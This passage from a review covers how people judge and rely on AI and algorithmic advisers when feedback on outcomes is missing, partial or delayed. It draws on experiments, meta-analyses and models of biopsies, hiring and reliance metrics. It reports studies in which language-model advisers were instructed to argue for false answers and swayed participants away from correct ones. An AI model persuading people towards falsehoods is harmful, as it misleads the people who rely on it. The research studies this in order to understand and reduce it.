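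These two experiments took place at different times, and the fifth question was one that participants had felt very unsure about, which made them easy to sway. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues dealt with both problems by randomly deciding who got feedback and by using, as the fifth question, the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, 67% of participants followed the adviser with the perfect record and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

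#### Learning about the adviser and judging the case

On the fifth question in the third experiment, the adviser's answer was always wrong and the participant's first answer was always right, so every switch to the adviser's answer was over-reliance by the usual laboratory definition. RSR, the share of such cases in which people kept their own correct answer, was 79% among people who had learned from feedback that the adviser was useless and 33% among those who had learned that it was excellent. RAIR could not be calculated because there were no cases in which the adviser was right and the participant's first answer was wrong.

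But the people with the lowest score had good reason to think the adviser was reliable. They had just seen it answer all four questions correctly, including two that they had answered wrongly with high confidence. Their confidence was a poor guide on these questions: 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The gap between 67% and 21% is good evidence that people learned how reliable the adviser had been, but it doesn't show that feedback made them better at spotting a wrong answer from a reliable adviser.

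The first experiment supports the same conclusion. The adviser was right about the fifth question for roughly half the participants, so people could improve their accuracy by following it in some cases and rejecting it in others. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

People also learned less from the feedback than they could have. If a question has only two answers and the adviser is always wrong, the right answer is the one it didn't recommend. Someone who had fully learned from the adviser's four errors in a row would have kept their own answer to the fifth question, but 61% of participants in the first experiment switched to the adviser's.

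#### What people noticed without feedback

Participants who got no feedback could still partly tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But rejecting several false answers did not make them warier of the adviser later. In the second experiment, participants followed all three advisers about equally on the fifth question, although in a survey afterwards they rated the one with the perfect record as wrong less often than the other two. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

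This ability to resist falsehoods depended on how confident people were at the start. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that language-model arguments for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over those for a falsehood when the participant was 90% confident, but only about 1 point at 50%. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to resist a false argument.

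Participants couldn't tell from feedback why an adviser was wrong, either. After the first experiment, those who had talked to the always-wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

These numbers may not apply elsewhere. Few real advisers are wrong every time, and a model that argues for an assigned answer may behave differently from one that makes a mistake unprompted. Participants were not paid for accuracy and had only five short conversations in one sitting. A nurse who has used the same tool for two years has had far more chances to notice patterns in its advice, and knows far more about patients than most students know about billiard balls. The first three experiments also used only GPT-4.5, and the fourth used only GPT-5.

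### Whether feedback improves joint decisions

A person may learn to trust a good adviser and still decide no better than the adviser would alone. Berger and colleagues therefore looked at synergy, which they define as the person and the AI together doing better than whichever of them does better alone. They measured it with Hedges' *g*, which is approximately:

*g* = (joint performance − performance of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

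A *g* of 0.3 means that the pair outperformed the better partner by about a third of a standard deviation, and a negative *g* means that the pair did worse than the better partner. Vaccaro and co-workers had found a negative average *g* across 370 results. Berger and colleagues re-analysed those results according to whether participants got outcome feedback and whether the AI explained its advice.

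| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Those with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

The brackets hold 95% credible intervals, ranges with a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model. The differences are separate estimates, so they don't exactly equal the gap between the columns.

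When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the algorithm together did worse than the better of the two alone. This is the clearest result in the table. The estimate for explanations with feedback is positive, but its interval includes zero and it draws on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

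Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened. This is plausible because an explanation can make a wrong recommendation sound as sensible as a right one, and people who never learn the answer can't find out which kinds of explanation to believe. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues partly supports this. The adviser led 42% of participants to abandon a correct answer when it conversed with them, but only 17% when it gave a one-line hint. However, conversation was more persuasive than a hint whether or not participants received feedback, so feedback did not remove the danger.

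None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the re-analysis can't show that feedback caused the improvement. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI. If researchers gave feedback more often in such tasks, synergy would look higher in the studies with feedback even if the feedback did nothing. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis 12 times, each time adding one characteristic from the original meta-analysis, and the result stayed in the same direction. This makes confounding less likely but doesn't rule out a difference that nobody recorded.

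The comparison may also understate what feedback can do, because most studies report average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, when participants had little chance to learn. Only three of the ten studies with feedback looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

### Using one's own answers as the key

People who get no feedback can still compare the advice with their own opinions. If they believe they are usually right and an adviser keeps agreeing with them, they may naturally conclude that the adviser is usually right too.

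This makes the person an evaluator whose reference answers are sometimes wrong, so the same agreement formula applies. Suppose you are right 70% of the time and your mistakes are independent of the adviser's. An adviser that is right 80% of the time will agree with you in 62% of cases, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree in 54%. You can in principle tell them apart, but their 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement.

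Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people give more weight to an adviser's agreement when they feel sure of their own answer. Suppose you are right 70% of the time overall. In half of the cases you feel sure and are right 90% of the time, and in the other half you are guessing and are right 50% of the time.

| | Adviser right 80% of the time | Adviser right 60% of the time | Difference |
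|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all cases | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Agreement when you feel sure | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Agreement when you are guessing | 50% | 50% | None |

Without feedback, you can still detect most of the real difference in accuracy between advisers from how often each one agrees with you when you feel sure, though you learn nothing from agreement when you are guessing. This method works only if your confidence tracks your accuracy.

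To test whether people can learn this way, Pescetelli and Yeung showed 46 volunteers two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and asked which had more. Four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, then gave their opinions. Two were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when it sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

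Both groups gave more weight to the accurate advisers and to those whose confidence was informative, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. With only 23 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest difference. In the group without feedback, the advisers' accuracy clearly affected how far people moved towards the advice, but its effect on stated trust fell just short of statistical significance.

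#### Why the advisers in the conversations were harder to judge

Without feedback, the volunteers in the dot experiment learned something about their advisers, but the students who talked to language models apparently did not. Practice may be one reason, since each volunteer met each adviser about a hundred times. A more important reason is that Jones and colleagues had made agreement useless as a clue.

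They did this by choosing, for the first four conversations, two questions that the participant had confidently got right and two that the participant had confidently got wrong. The adviser that was always right agreed with the participant's right answers and disagreed with the wrong ones. The adviser that was always wrong did the reverse. Both agreed with the participant half the time, so a participant who judged them by how often they agreed with confident answers would have found them equally good.

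The experiment shows what happens when people's confidence doesn't indicate whether they are right. This is realistic for trick questions in physics, and perhaps for a new doctor diagnosing a rare disease. An experienced radiologist reading routine scans is probably more like the participants in the dot experiment, at least on easy cases.

#### When agreement rewards the wrong adviser

Agreement with an adviser misleads people when both make the same mistakes. Lu and Yin (2021) studied this problem in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. They gave 301 online workers advice from a model but no feedback, and asked them to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again.

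Most people felt sure about the first 20 cases. In a pilot study, the majority's answer was right in 14 of them and wrong in the other six. Lu and Yin set up three models that were each right in 14 of the 20 cases but agreed with the majority to different degrees.

| | Model that always agreed with the majority | Model that agreed in 8 of 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 14 cases most people got right | 14 | 8 |
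| Right, of the 6 cases most people got wrong | 0 | 6 |
| Total right | 14 | 14 |

The model that always agreed could not correct any of the majority's six mistakes. The other model could correct all six, so someone who knew when to follow it could have got all 20 cases right. But participants thought the model that always agreed was more accurate, and they relied on it more in ten later cases where they felt less sure and all the models gave identical advice. They relied on it more whether the later advice was right or wrong, so agreement tended to raise RAIR and lower RSR, as any general rise in compliance does.

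In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model's overall accuracy had been either 50% or 80%, but not which cases it had got wrong. Given only this figure, participants relied more on the more accurate model, and how often the model had earlier agreed with them no longer had a clear effect.

People can also use that figure to judge their own accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time and disagrees with you in half the cases, you can't have been right more than 70% of the time. Even if you were both right in the 50% of cases where you agreed, you can have been right in at most another 20%, where the model was wrong. Lu and Yin suggest that some participants reasoned roughly like this and came to doubt themselves. Participants seemed to rely slightly more on an accurate model that had often disagreed with them, though the difference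 was not statistically significant.

#### A study that found little effect of agreement

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) expected people to rely more on an algorithm whose predictions agreed with their own, but found little sign that they did. Homophily is the tendency to favour those who resemble oneself. The researchers asked 493 online workers to predict whether defendants in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years. Ten of the first 15 cases were hard, and the algorithm agreed with each participant on nine, five or one of those ten. Half the participants learned after each case whether the defendant had been re-arrested.

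In the next 15 cases, the people whose algorithm had agreed with them most often did not rely on it noticeably more than the others did. There was weak evidence that people who got no feedback relied more on an algorithm that had agreed with them five times than on one that had agreed once, but nine agreements did not increase reliance further.

This result conflicts less with Lu and Yin's than it seems to, because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement only in cases that people found hard. Participants were right in 45% of those cases. At that level, an adviser that is right 80% of the time would agree with them in 47% of cases, and one that is right 60% of the time would agree in 49%. Agreement therefore carried almost no information about the adviser's accuracy, and people were right to ignore it. In a third experiment, Lu and Yin likewise found that disagreement in cases where people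 felt sure reduced reliance, but only if they had also felt sure in the cases where they agreed. It may also have mattered that Fogliato and colleagues told participants the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, and that they excluded 369 of their original 862 participants for failing attention checks.

Agreement affected how confident people felt. Among participants without feedback, those whose algorithm had agreed with them five times out of ten rated their own predictive ability about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale than those whose algorithm had agreed only once. Reliance scores such as RAIR and RSR don't capture this effect because they cover only disagreements. For example, a judge who is already inclined to jail someone may become surer of the decision and less willing to hear an objection when the algorithm agrees.

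Outcome feedback reduced reliance on the algorithm. Among people whose predictions had rarely matched the algorithm's, final predictions matched in 76% of cases without feedback and 66% with it. People may have rejected good advice along with bad, so the drop in reliance isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Algorithm aversion when nobody sees the errors

The best-known finding about people who watch an algorithm make mistakes comes from the 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose experiment on business-school students was described earlier. They wrote in their subtitle that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err", and they called this "algorithm aversion". Such avoidance can be an error because an algorithm can make many mistakes and still be better than the person who rejects it.

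If people abandon an algorithm because they see it make errors, then people who never see its errors should keep relying on it as much as they did at the start. They would keep using a good adviser after one bad case, but they would also keep using a bad adviser.

The conversations with language models fit this prediction. Without feedback, participants in the second experiment relied heavily on the adviser from the beginning, and their reliance did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these advisers starts high and that people lose it when they see errors, rather than gain it as they see successes.

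Their fourth experiment also allows a comparison between AI and human advisers, with feedback for everyone. Among participants whose AI adviser was right half the time, the share who switched when it disagreed with them fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last. With an equally accurate human adviser, the share fell only from 50% to 45%. Participants seemed to penalise the AI more for its mistakes, but they had also trusted it more at the start, and they did not show aversion in the sense of abandoning it altogether. Even after being wrong half the time, the AI was about as persuasive as a human who had been right every time (51%).

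The 2015 result concerned forecasts from a statistical model, while Jones and colleagues studied fluent conversation about science questions, so the two results may differ for reasons unrelated to feedback. Earlier research had found both under-use of algorithms and the opposite tendency, which Jennifer Logg and co-workers named "algorithm appreciation" in 2019.

A person may also see errors without any outcome feedback. When the Allegheny score fell from 14 to 7 on a second run, with no apparent change in the data, staff could tell that at least one score was wrong. But when an algorithm contradicts something a person feels sure about, the person may count that as a mistake, even if the algorithm is right, and trust it less. Lu and Yin's participants relied least on the model that disagreed with them most, though it was as accurate as the others. Where nobody ever learns the right answer,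 people could therefore distrust an algorithm that corrects a common misconception and continue to trust one that repeats it.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth and colleagues distinguish between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, people get accurate and timely feedback, can see the features of a case that predict the outcome, and face similar conditions when they apply what they have learned. In a wicked one, the feedback is noisy, late or misleading, the useful features are hidden, or the conditions change. Experience makes people better judges in a kind environment, but in a wicked one it can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

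The dot experiment gave the feedback group good conditions for learning about their advisers. A tone sounded immediately after each wrong answer, the tone was always correct, and the advisers behaved the same way for 500 trials. The conversations with feedback also offered good conditions for the first four questions, but participants who had learned that the adviser was always right then got a fifth question on which it might be wrong. What they had learned was accurate for the first four questions, but it misled many of them on the fifth.

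People who know they have never learned how any case turned out have a reason to be modest about their view of the adviser. But feedback that covers only some cases, or arrives years later, may mislead professionals into feeling well informed when they are not.

Prompt feedback on every case can also mislead if the answers people are shown are unreliable. Suppose a hospital showed each radiologist a senior colleague's reading immediately after every scan. An AI adviser that always gave the same reading as the colleague, mistakes included, would seem perfect. A radiologist who learned from this feedback would come to trust that adviser more than a better one that corrected the colleague's mistakes.

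## What people learn from selected or late outcomes

Correct feedback can still mislead if it covers only some cases. Unlike someone who has never seen an outcome, a loan officer who sees results only for approved loans has years of successes to point to. The officer may take them as proof of good judgment, or as proof that an adviser was wrong to warn against some of those loans.

### How a recruiter without skill grows confident

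The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth explained in 1978 how people can become more confident in their judgment without being good at it. For example, a recruiter hires the applicants who seem likely to do well and rejects the rest. To test this judgment, the recruiter would have to compare how the two groups perform, but only sees how the hires perform. The share of hires who do well will be high if the recruiter chooses well, but also if most applicants would have done well anyway, or if training and encouragement on the job improve people's performance.

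In the invented example below, 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 800 of the applicants would do well without training. Half of the hires who would have failed without the firm's training do well with it.

| Recruiter | Hires who would do well untrained | Hires who do well after training | Rejected applicants who would have done well untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses well | 96 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 704 of 900 (78%) |
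| Chooses at random | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Chooses slightly worse than at random | 70 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 730 of 900 (81%) |

Let *b* be the share of applicants who would do well untrained, *s* the amount that the recruiter's choices add to it, and *t* the share of failures that training prevents:

Observed success rate = (*b* + *s*) + *t* × (1 − *b* − *s*)

For the worst recruiter, *s* is −0.1, and the observed rate is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 85%. All three recruiters see at least 85% of their hires succeed. The last column would help tell them apart, but nobody at the firm can see it.

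In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, confidence depends on experience and on the frequency and importance of good and bad results. A long career can therefore raise confidence without adding any evidence of skill. If 90% of applicants would do well, a recruiter who chooses at random will have about 900 successes to remember after 1,000 hires. A skilled recruiter may feel much less sure in a field where only 20% of applicants would do well, because even doubling that rate leaves 60 failures in every 100 hires.

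The same arithmetic can lead a recruiter to distrust a useful adviser. Suppose the adviser warns against 100 of the 1,000 applicants, and only 50 of them would do well without training. If the recruiter hires and trains all 100, 75 succeed, and the recruiter may conclude that the adviser is wrong three times out of four. But 25% of these hires fail, compared with about 8% of similar hires from the other 900. The recruiter could discover this difference by comparing the failure rates of the two groups, but not by counting how often the warnings came true.

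### A doctor who learns only from biopsies

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a mathematical model of someone who learns about an adviser from selected outcomes. Their example is a doctor who decides, with a machine's advice, whether to perform biopsies. The model assumes that:

- The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, and this never changes. The doctor knows how accurate each type would be, but not which type this machine is.
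- A doctor who was certain the machine was better would follow it whenever they disagreed, and one who was certain it was worse would ignore it.
- The doctor's errors and the machine's errors are independent once the patient's true condition is fixed.
- The doctor always does what seems best for the current patient, and never performs a biopsy just to test the machine.
- A biopsy reveals whether the machine was right. Without one, the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same.

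The last assumption is what *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls verification bias. After each biopsy, the doctor updates the odds that the machine is better using Bayes' rule:

New odds = old odds × (chance that a better machine would give this reading ÷ chance that a worse machine would)

Both chances are for a patient whose true condition the biopsy has just revealed. The following invented figures satisfy the model's conditions.

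| | Better machine | Worse machine | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers flagged | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 10% | 30% | 20% |

A biopsy that confirms a cancer the machine flagged raises the odds by half (90 ÷ 60), and one that shows a false alarm cuts them to a third of their previous value (10 ÷ 30).

#### A good machine and a rare disease

Suppose the machine is the better one, 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the doctor performs a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is at least 10%. A doctor who trusts the machine performs biopsies on the patients it flags, 90 with cancer and 90 without. Each false alarm lowers the doctor's trust more than each confirmed cancer raises it, so the doctor stops trusting the machine even though it is performing exactly as a better machine should.

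The doctor has left out the 820 patients the machine did not flag. The worse machine would have flagged 330 people instead of 180, so the small number of flags is itself good evidence that this is the better machine.

Once trust has fallen far enough, the doctor goes back to personal judgment and biopsies some patients whom the machine had cleared. These biopsies show that the machine correctly cleared most of the healthy patients whom the doctor suspected. Trust recovers, the doctor starts following the machine again, and the false alarms begin to dominate as before, so the doctor never settles on either view.

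#### A poor machine and a common disease

In another example, a doctor uses the worse machine to detect a condition that 700 of 1,000 patients have. The doctor considers treatment worthwhile only if the chance of having the condition is at least 70%. Treatment, like a biopsy, reveals whether the patient had it. A doctor who trusts the machine treats the 510 patients it flags and finds that it was right about 420 of them. The doctor never learns about the 280 patients it missed, because they go untreated. The doctor's trust grows for the same reason as the confidence of the recruiter who chose at random. Most people in the group have the condition, so most of the machine's positive readings are correct.

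A doctor who was sceptical of the machine at first would treat patients using their own judgment, find many of the cases the machine missed and correctly reject it. Two equally careful doctors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same machine because their initial opinions or first few cases differed.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the result depends on how common the condition is. For the figures above, the result changes at a prevalence of about 23% for the better machine and 58% for the worse one.

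| | Condition rarer than the dividing line | Condition more common than the dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| Better machine | Trust rises and falls forever | Doctor settles on the right view |
| Worse machine | Doctor settles on the right view | Doctor settles on one view, which may be wrong |

Neither failure requires a dislike of machines, so a manager who sees a doctor regularly overrule a better machine can't infer algorithm aversion from that alone. In the rare-cancer example, a doctor who mistrusts the better machine enough to give each of its errors more than about 2.3 times the proper weight will eventually reject it for good. But enough mistrust also prevents a doctor from settling on a worse machine.

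#### How much the assumption about missing cases matters

The results come from a proof about an idealised doctor, not from observing real ones, and they depend on the doctor ignoring cases without a biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the failures disappear if the doctor sees every outcome, or sees only the selected outcomes but draws the right conclusions from the machine's other readings. In the rare-cancer example, the doctor would learn the truth even by giving those readings only a little over a third of their proper weight. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people give them that much.

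### What people make of outcomes they don't see

Esponda and Vespa (2015), in *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté in common value environments*, asked 134 people at a New York University laboratory to choose between two projects 100 times. The risky project paid 5 points if it was good and 1 if it was bad. The safe project's payoff changed each round, and participants saw it before choosing. Two computers voted at the same time as the participant, and the majority decided. Participants saw the computers' votes only after casting their own, so the computers were not advisers. Participants learned whether the risky project was good only if it won the vote.

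The risky project was good a quarter of the time, though nobody told the participants this. For about half of them, the computers voted at random. For the others, both computers always voted for a good risky project, and each voted for a bad one only a third of the time, which filtered out many of the bad projects. Depending on how these participants voted, between 38% and 75% of the risky projects they saw go ahead were good.

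Participants with informed computers should always have voted for the safe project, because their own vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which never happened when the risky project was good. But they became more willing to take the risk. Among the roughly four in five participants whose choices had settled by the end, those with informed computers would, on average, accept the risky project when the safe one was worth less than about 2.4 points, compared with 2.0 for those whose computers voted at random.

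Whenever a participant's vote for the risky project was decisive, the project turned out to be bad. Almost nobody worked out what this meant, although participants gave these rounds about three times as much weight as the others. In a similar experiment, Esponda and Vespa told people the odds and how the computers voted, and between 20% and 50% found the right strategy.

#### Learning from other people's successes

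In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) studied people who learn from what happened to others. Each project in their first experiment had three scores from 1 to 10 and succeeded if they totalled at least 22. Each investor saw only one of the three scores, along with the results of projects that earlier participants had chosen to fund.

A project that scores 5 on the first dimension has a 10% chance of success. If earlier investors funded only projects that scored 8 or more on the second dimension, 30% of the funded projects that scored 5 on the first would have succeeded. An investor who judges by the funded projects alone will think the chance of success is three times as high as it is.

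Participants made this kind of mistake and invested too readily, even though the researchers had explained how scores determined success. The problem got worse when the researchers replaced one in three human players with a computer that invested without bias. Better investors fund better projects, so anyone who forgets how they chose will be more optimistic after seeing their results. The bias disappeared when investors judged projects in much the same way, because a later investor could recognise the features that had led an earlier one to invest.

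A second experiment, run online, separated mistaken beliefs from a taste for risk by comparing each person's investments with their choices in lotteries with stated odds. The vast majority of participants were at least partly naive about selection, though fewer were when the researchers simplified the process. Neither experiment included an algorithmic adviser, as the computer players were other investors.

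#### Filling the gaps with one's own predictions

When people don't learn how a case turned out, they may also remember it as having had the outcome they considered most likely. Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist proposed this in *Constructivist coding* (2007), and a later paper, *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, reports three experiments that support it. Both papers study people's own judgments, without an algorithmic adviser.

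If the recruiter in the earlier example does this, and thinks everyone turned away was likely to fail, they will remember 900 failures, although 720 of those people would have done well. The recruiter's confidence then comes partly from these imagined failures and partly from the successful hires.

The effect on trust in an adviser could be worse than in De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, where a case without a biopsy leaves the doctor's opinion unchanged. Suppose a doctor overrules 100 of a machine's recommendations for a biopsy, correctly believing that each patient has a 20% chance of cancer. Because each patient probably has no cancer, the doctor may remember the machine as wrong all 100 times, even though about 20 of the patients had cancer. A doctor who trusts the machine could instead remember every patient it cleared as healthy. Both would find support for their initial opinions. None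 of these experiments tested this, but researchers could ask doctors, some weeks later, how often an adviser they had overruled had been right.

### Two advisers and one final score

When outcomes arrive late, people also have to work out which piece of advice caused them. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Each participant had five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. About once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one adviser suggested how many aircraft should defend and the other how many should attack. The participant decided how many to send, and saw a final score when the game ended. The analysis covers 26 people who each played six games.

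The timing of the defence mattered most, and the timing of the attack had a smaller effect. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several together as soon as the enemy arrived.

After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They were much less likely to do so after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and in effect the wrong adviser.

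However, the players may not have been blaming the attack adviser. Parakh and Feigh note that someone who thinks the defence was too weak might hold back attacking aircraft as a reserve. Some players also changed their defence after losing. The conclusion about blame is based on changes in strategy, not on what players said about who was at fault.

The experiment can't show that delay caused the misplaced corrections, because every player received the score in the same way. Players could also see a running score during the game, so not all the feedback came late. A better test would randomly assign some players to learn, after each decision, how much damage it had prevented or caused.

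The researchers also used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the harder games. Scores tended to be higher in the easy games, so players who judged the advisers by those scores would tend to prefer the worse ones. Similarly, a hospital that first tries a new tool on its most difficult patients could underrate it.

### Colleagues, audits and case reviews

None of these experiments tested professionals who had an algorithmic adviser and saw only selected outcomes. The neglect of missing cases is the finding most likely to apply to such professionals, because it appeared in quite different tasks and persisted through 100 rounds of practice. The result about blame is much less secure because it comes from one small study of video-game players.

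Professionals may know things the participants didn't, such as how common a disease is and how patients come to be referred. Esponda and Vespa's comparison suggests that such knowledge helps some people, though at least half of those who had it still made mistakes. Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. Barron and colleagues cite Koehler and Mercer's finding that both experts and novices failed to allow for fund companies advertising only their best-performing funds.

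Colleagues can supply some of the missing outcomes. A strict loan officer can look at what happened to the borrowers a more lenient colleague approved, much as Lakkaraju and colleagues' method compares judges. This helps if the two officers get similar applicants and the strict one knows why the other approved them. If the colleague relied on something that isn't in the file, the strict officer is in the same position as the investors in Barron and colleagues' study, and may wrongly conclude that the adviser is too cautious.

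An audit that follows up a random sample of rejected cases gives better evidence. If the firm in the hiring example also hired 50 rejected applicants at random and compared everyone before training, the best recruiter would see about 78% of the rejected applicants do well, compared with 96% of the recruiter's own choices. A sample of 50 would probably show that difference, but it could not reliably distinguish the recruiter who chooses at random from the one who does slightly worse.

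Delay can also affect which outcomes a professional learns from first. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists could soon learn whether a woman they recalled after an extra-high-risk mark had cancer, but if they didn't recall a marked woman, a cancer they had missed might not appear until much later. The early results could strengthen radiologists' trust in the marks and in their own ability to tell which marks to ignore, before there was any evidence that they were ignoring the right ones.

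Case reviews often have the reverse bias, because organisations tend to hold them after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose a child-protection hotline dismisses 1,000 calls, 300 of which had a high score from the tool. Five of the children later suffer serious harm, and four of those five had high scores. Staff who attend only the five reviews will hear that the tool gave warning in four cases out of five, and may decide never to overrule it again. They won't hear about the other 296 calls with high scores, where no such harm followed. These staff see how often the tool missed a disaster but not how often it raised a false alarm, the opposite of what the doctor sees in De Véricourt and Gurkan's model. Including some randomly chosen dismissed calls in the reviews would let staff see the false alarms too.

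## What appropriate reliance can mean when correctness cannot be checked

Adding randomly chosen calls to a hotline's case reviews helps only if somebody knows what happened to those children. Often nobody does, and a sceptic might conclude that there is then no way to judge how professionals use advice. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reliance is appropriate only if it tracks correct advice, which means following advice that is right and rejecting advice that is wrong.
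2. In much professional work, nobody can establish case by case whether the advice was right.
3. Nobody can therefore call reliance in that work appropriate or inappropriate.

Premise 1 is the usual laboratory definition, and disputed diagnoses, missing loan outcomes and treated patients all support premise 2.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only about what we can know. A doctor's reliance could be appropriate without anyone being able to show it. The exception is a case with no correct answer, such as an X-ray that two radiologists label differently because they define "abnormal" differently.

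The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 2. RAIR and RSR are averages over many cases, and an evaluator can sometimes estimate an average, or the difference between two averages, without knowing the answer in each case. The Dane County researchers estimated how access to a score changed judges' error rate, although they couldn't calculate the error rate itself.

### A nodule that nobody biopsies

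Suppose a program that reads chest scans flags a nodule, a small spot in the lung that may be cancer, and recommends a biopsy. The radiologist thought the nodule was harmless before seeing the flag and still thinks so. The patient moves abroad without having a biopsy, so the hospital will never learn whether the program was right.

The hospital has results from an earlier study that followed up every patient with a nodule of this kind. The program had flagged 1,000 nodules that radiologists first thought harmless (the figures here are invented). Each patient had also had a scan two years before.

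| Compared with the older scan | Cancer | Harmless | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule unchanged | 3 | 582 | 0.5% |
| Nodule new or larger | 27 | 388 | 6.5% |
| All nodules | 30 | 970 | 3% |

Now suppose that three radiologists each dismiss a flag:

- Radiologist A opens the older scan, sees that the nodule hasn't changed, and writes this down as the reason.
- Radiologist B doesn't open the older scan, which would have shown no change.
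- Radiologist C opens the older scan, sees that the nodule has grown, and dismisses the flag anyway because the program flags too many nodules.

### Judging the dismissal by the true answer

Under the correctness standard, each dismissal was appropriate if the nodule was harmless and under-reliance if it was cancer. Since nobody will find out which it was, an evaluator can only give the chance that the dismissal was correct, which is 99.5% for A and B and 93.5% for C.

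Even an evaluator who knew the right answers would misjudge some decisions. The evaluator would approve more than nine in ten dismissals like C's, although C ignored a clear warning sign, and would count about one in 200 dismissals like A's as a mistake. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make the same point with a weather forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely hasn't made a bad decision just because the day stays dry.

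A defender of the correctness standard can reply that luck averages out over many cases. We would expect about five missed cancers among 1,000 dismissals like A's and about 65 among 1,000 like C's, so a long record would show that C misses more. Patients also want their cancers found, however well the doctor reasoned. These are good reasons to judge a long record by correctness, but they don't help an evaluator who has only one dismissal to judge, or a long record with most of the answers missing.

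### Judging it by the best choice available

Premise 1 ties appropriateness to the true answer. An evaluator could instead ask whether the person made the best choice given the information available. The best choice is the action with the highest expected score:

Expected score of an action = sum, over everything that might be true, of (its probability × the score for that action if it is true)

For the nodule, let *p* be the chance of cancer and *k* the number of unnecessary biopsies that would be as bad as missing one cancer. A biopsy is the better choice when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *k* must be greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. That threshold is 194 for an unchanged nodule and about 14 for one that has grown. If *k* is 20, A was right to dismiss the flag and C was wrong, whatever the nodules turned out to be.

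#### Measuring reliance against an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this idea to redefine reliance. They argue that the usual definition can lead to contradictions. When people with an AI adviser do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the errors come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance.

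Reliance can be defined as how often a person follows the adviser when the two disagree. The appropriate level is how often an ideal decision-maker would follow the adviser in those disagreements, knowing how likely each answer is to be right in each kind of case. Anything above that level is over-reliance, and anything below it is under-reliance.

They also separate two reasons for a poor score. A person may follow the adviser too often or too rarely, which causes reliance loss, or may follow it in the wrong cases, which causes discrimination loss. The calculation uses four scores:

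- *Baseline*: the score from always following the adviser or never following it, whichever is better.
- *Benchmark*: the ideal decision-maker's expected score.
- *Same-rate benchmark*: the best expected score for someone who follows the adviser exactly as often as the real person does.
- *Actual score*: what the person achieved.

Reliance loss = (benchmark − same-rate benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

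Discrimination loss = (same-rate benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the earlier example of 40 disagreements, the adviser was right in 24, and the person followed it in 22 and finished with 30 correct answers. Suppose 20 of the cases were visibly routine and the adviser was right in 18 of them, while the other 20 were visibly unusual and it was right in only six. An ideal decision-maker would follow it only in the routine cases and get 18 + 14 = 32 right. The baseline, always following the adviser, gets 24 right.

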